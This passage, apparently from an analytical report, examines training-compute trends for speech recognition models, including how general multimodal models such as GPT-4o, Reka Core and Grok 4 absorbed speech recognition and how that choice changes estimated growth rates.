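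A strong general model also needs less audio. *ConvexLLM* (2026) describes adapting such a model to audio with at most 271,000 hours of recordings. The adapted model scored higher than Kimi-Audio, which used about 13 million hours, on a test of how well models respond to spoken requests. That test measures more than transcription, but many customers wanted transcripts in order to respond to speech.

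### Which kind of stop was it?

Research on speech recognition didn't shrink. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) counted 27,000 speech recognition models on the company's site in November 2025. Many are probably small variations on a few originals, but the leaderboard had entries from 18 organisations in October 2025. Google, Microsoft, StepFun and Cohere also released new speech recognition models in the second half of 2026.

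Compute for speech-only models leveled off between 2020 and 2022 and seems to have grown slowly since. This is partly because extra accuracy on clean English was no longer worth much, while the need for low prices and short delays kept models small. The absorption of speech recognition into general models can't explain why the plateau began, because Epoch AI's table has no large general model with a speech label until Reka Core in April 2024. GPT-4o followed a month later.

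After that, the growth rate depends heavily on whether the training compute of general models that absorbed speech recognition counts as speech compute. Reka Core used 8.4e24 FLOP, GPT-4o 3.8e25 and Grok 4 5.0e26. If all of that compute counts, the domain's largest training run has grown 7.5x a year since ContextNet, faster than before the supposed stop. If none of it counts, the largest run found here is Meta's, at 1.2e23 FLOP, and growth was 1.6x a year.

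Whether speech stayed on its old 4.2x trend depends on how much of a general model's training concerns sound, which developers rarely disclose. To stay on that trend, speech would have needed about 10% of GPT-4o's compute in May 2024 and about 4% of Grok 4's in July 2025. Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder suggests that the part devoted to sound alone can be very small, since one pass over its 20 million hours of audio took 3.2e21 FLOP. But the language model behind an encoder also has to learn to use the sound, and nobody outside these companies can say how much of its training went into that.
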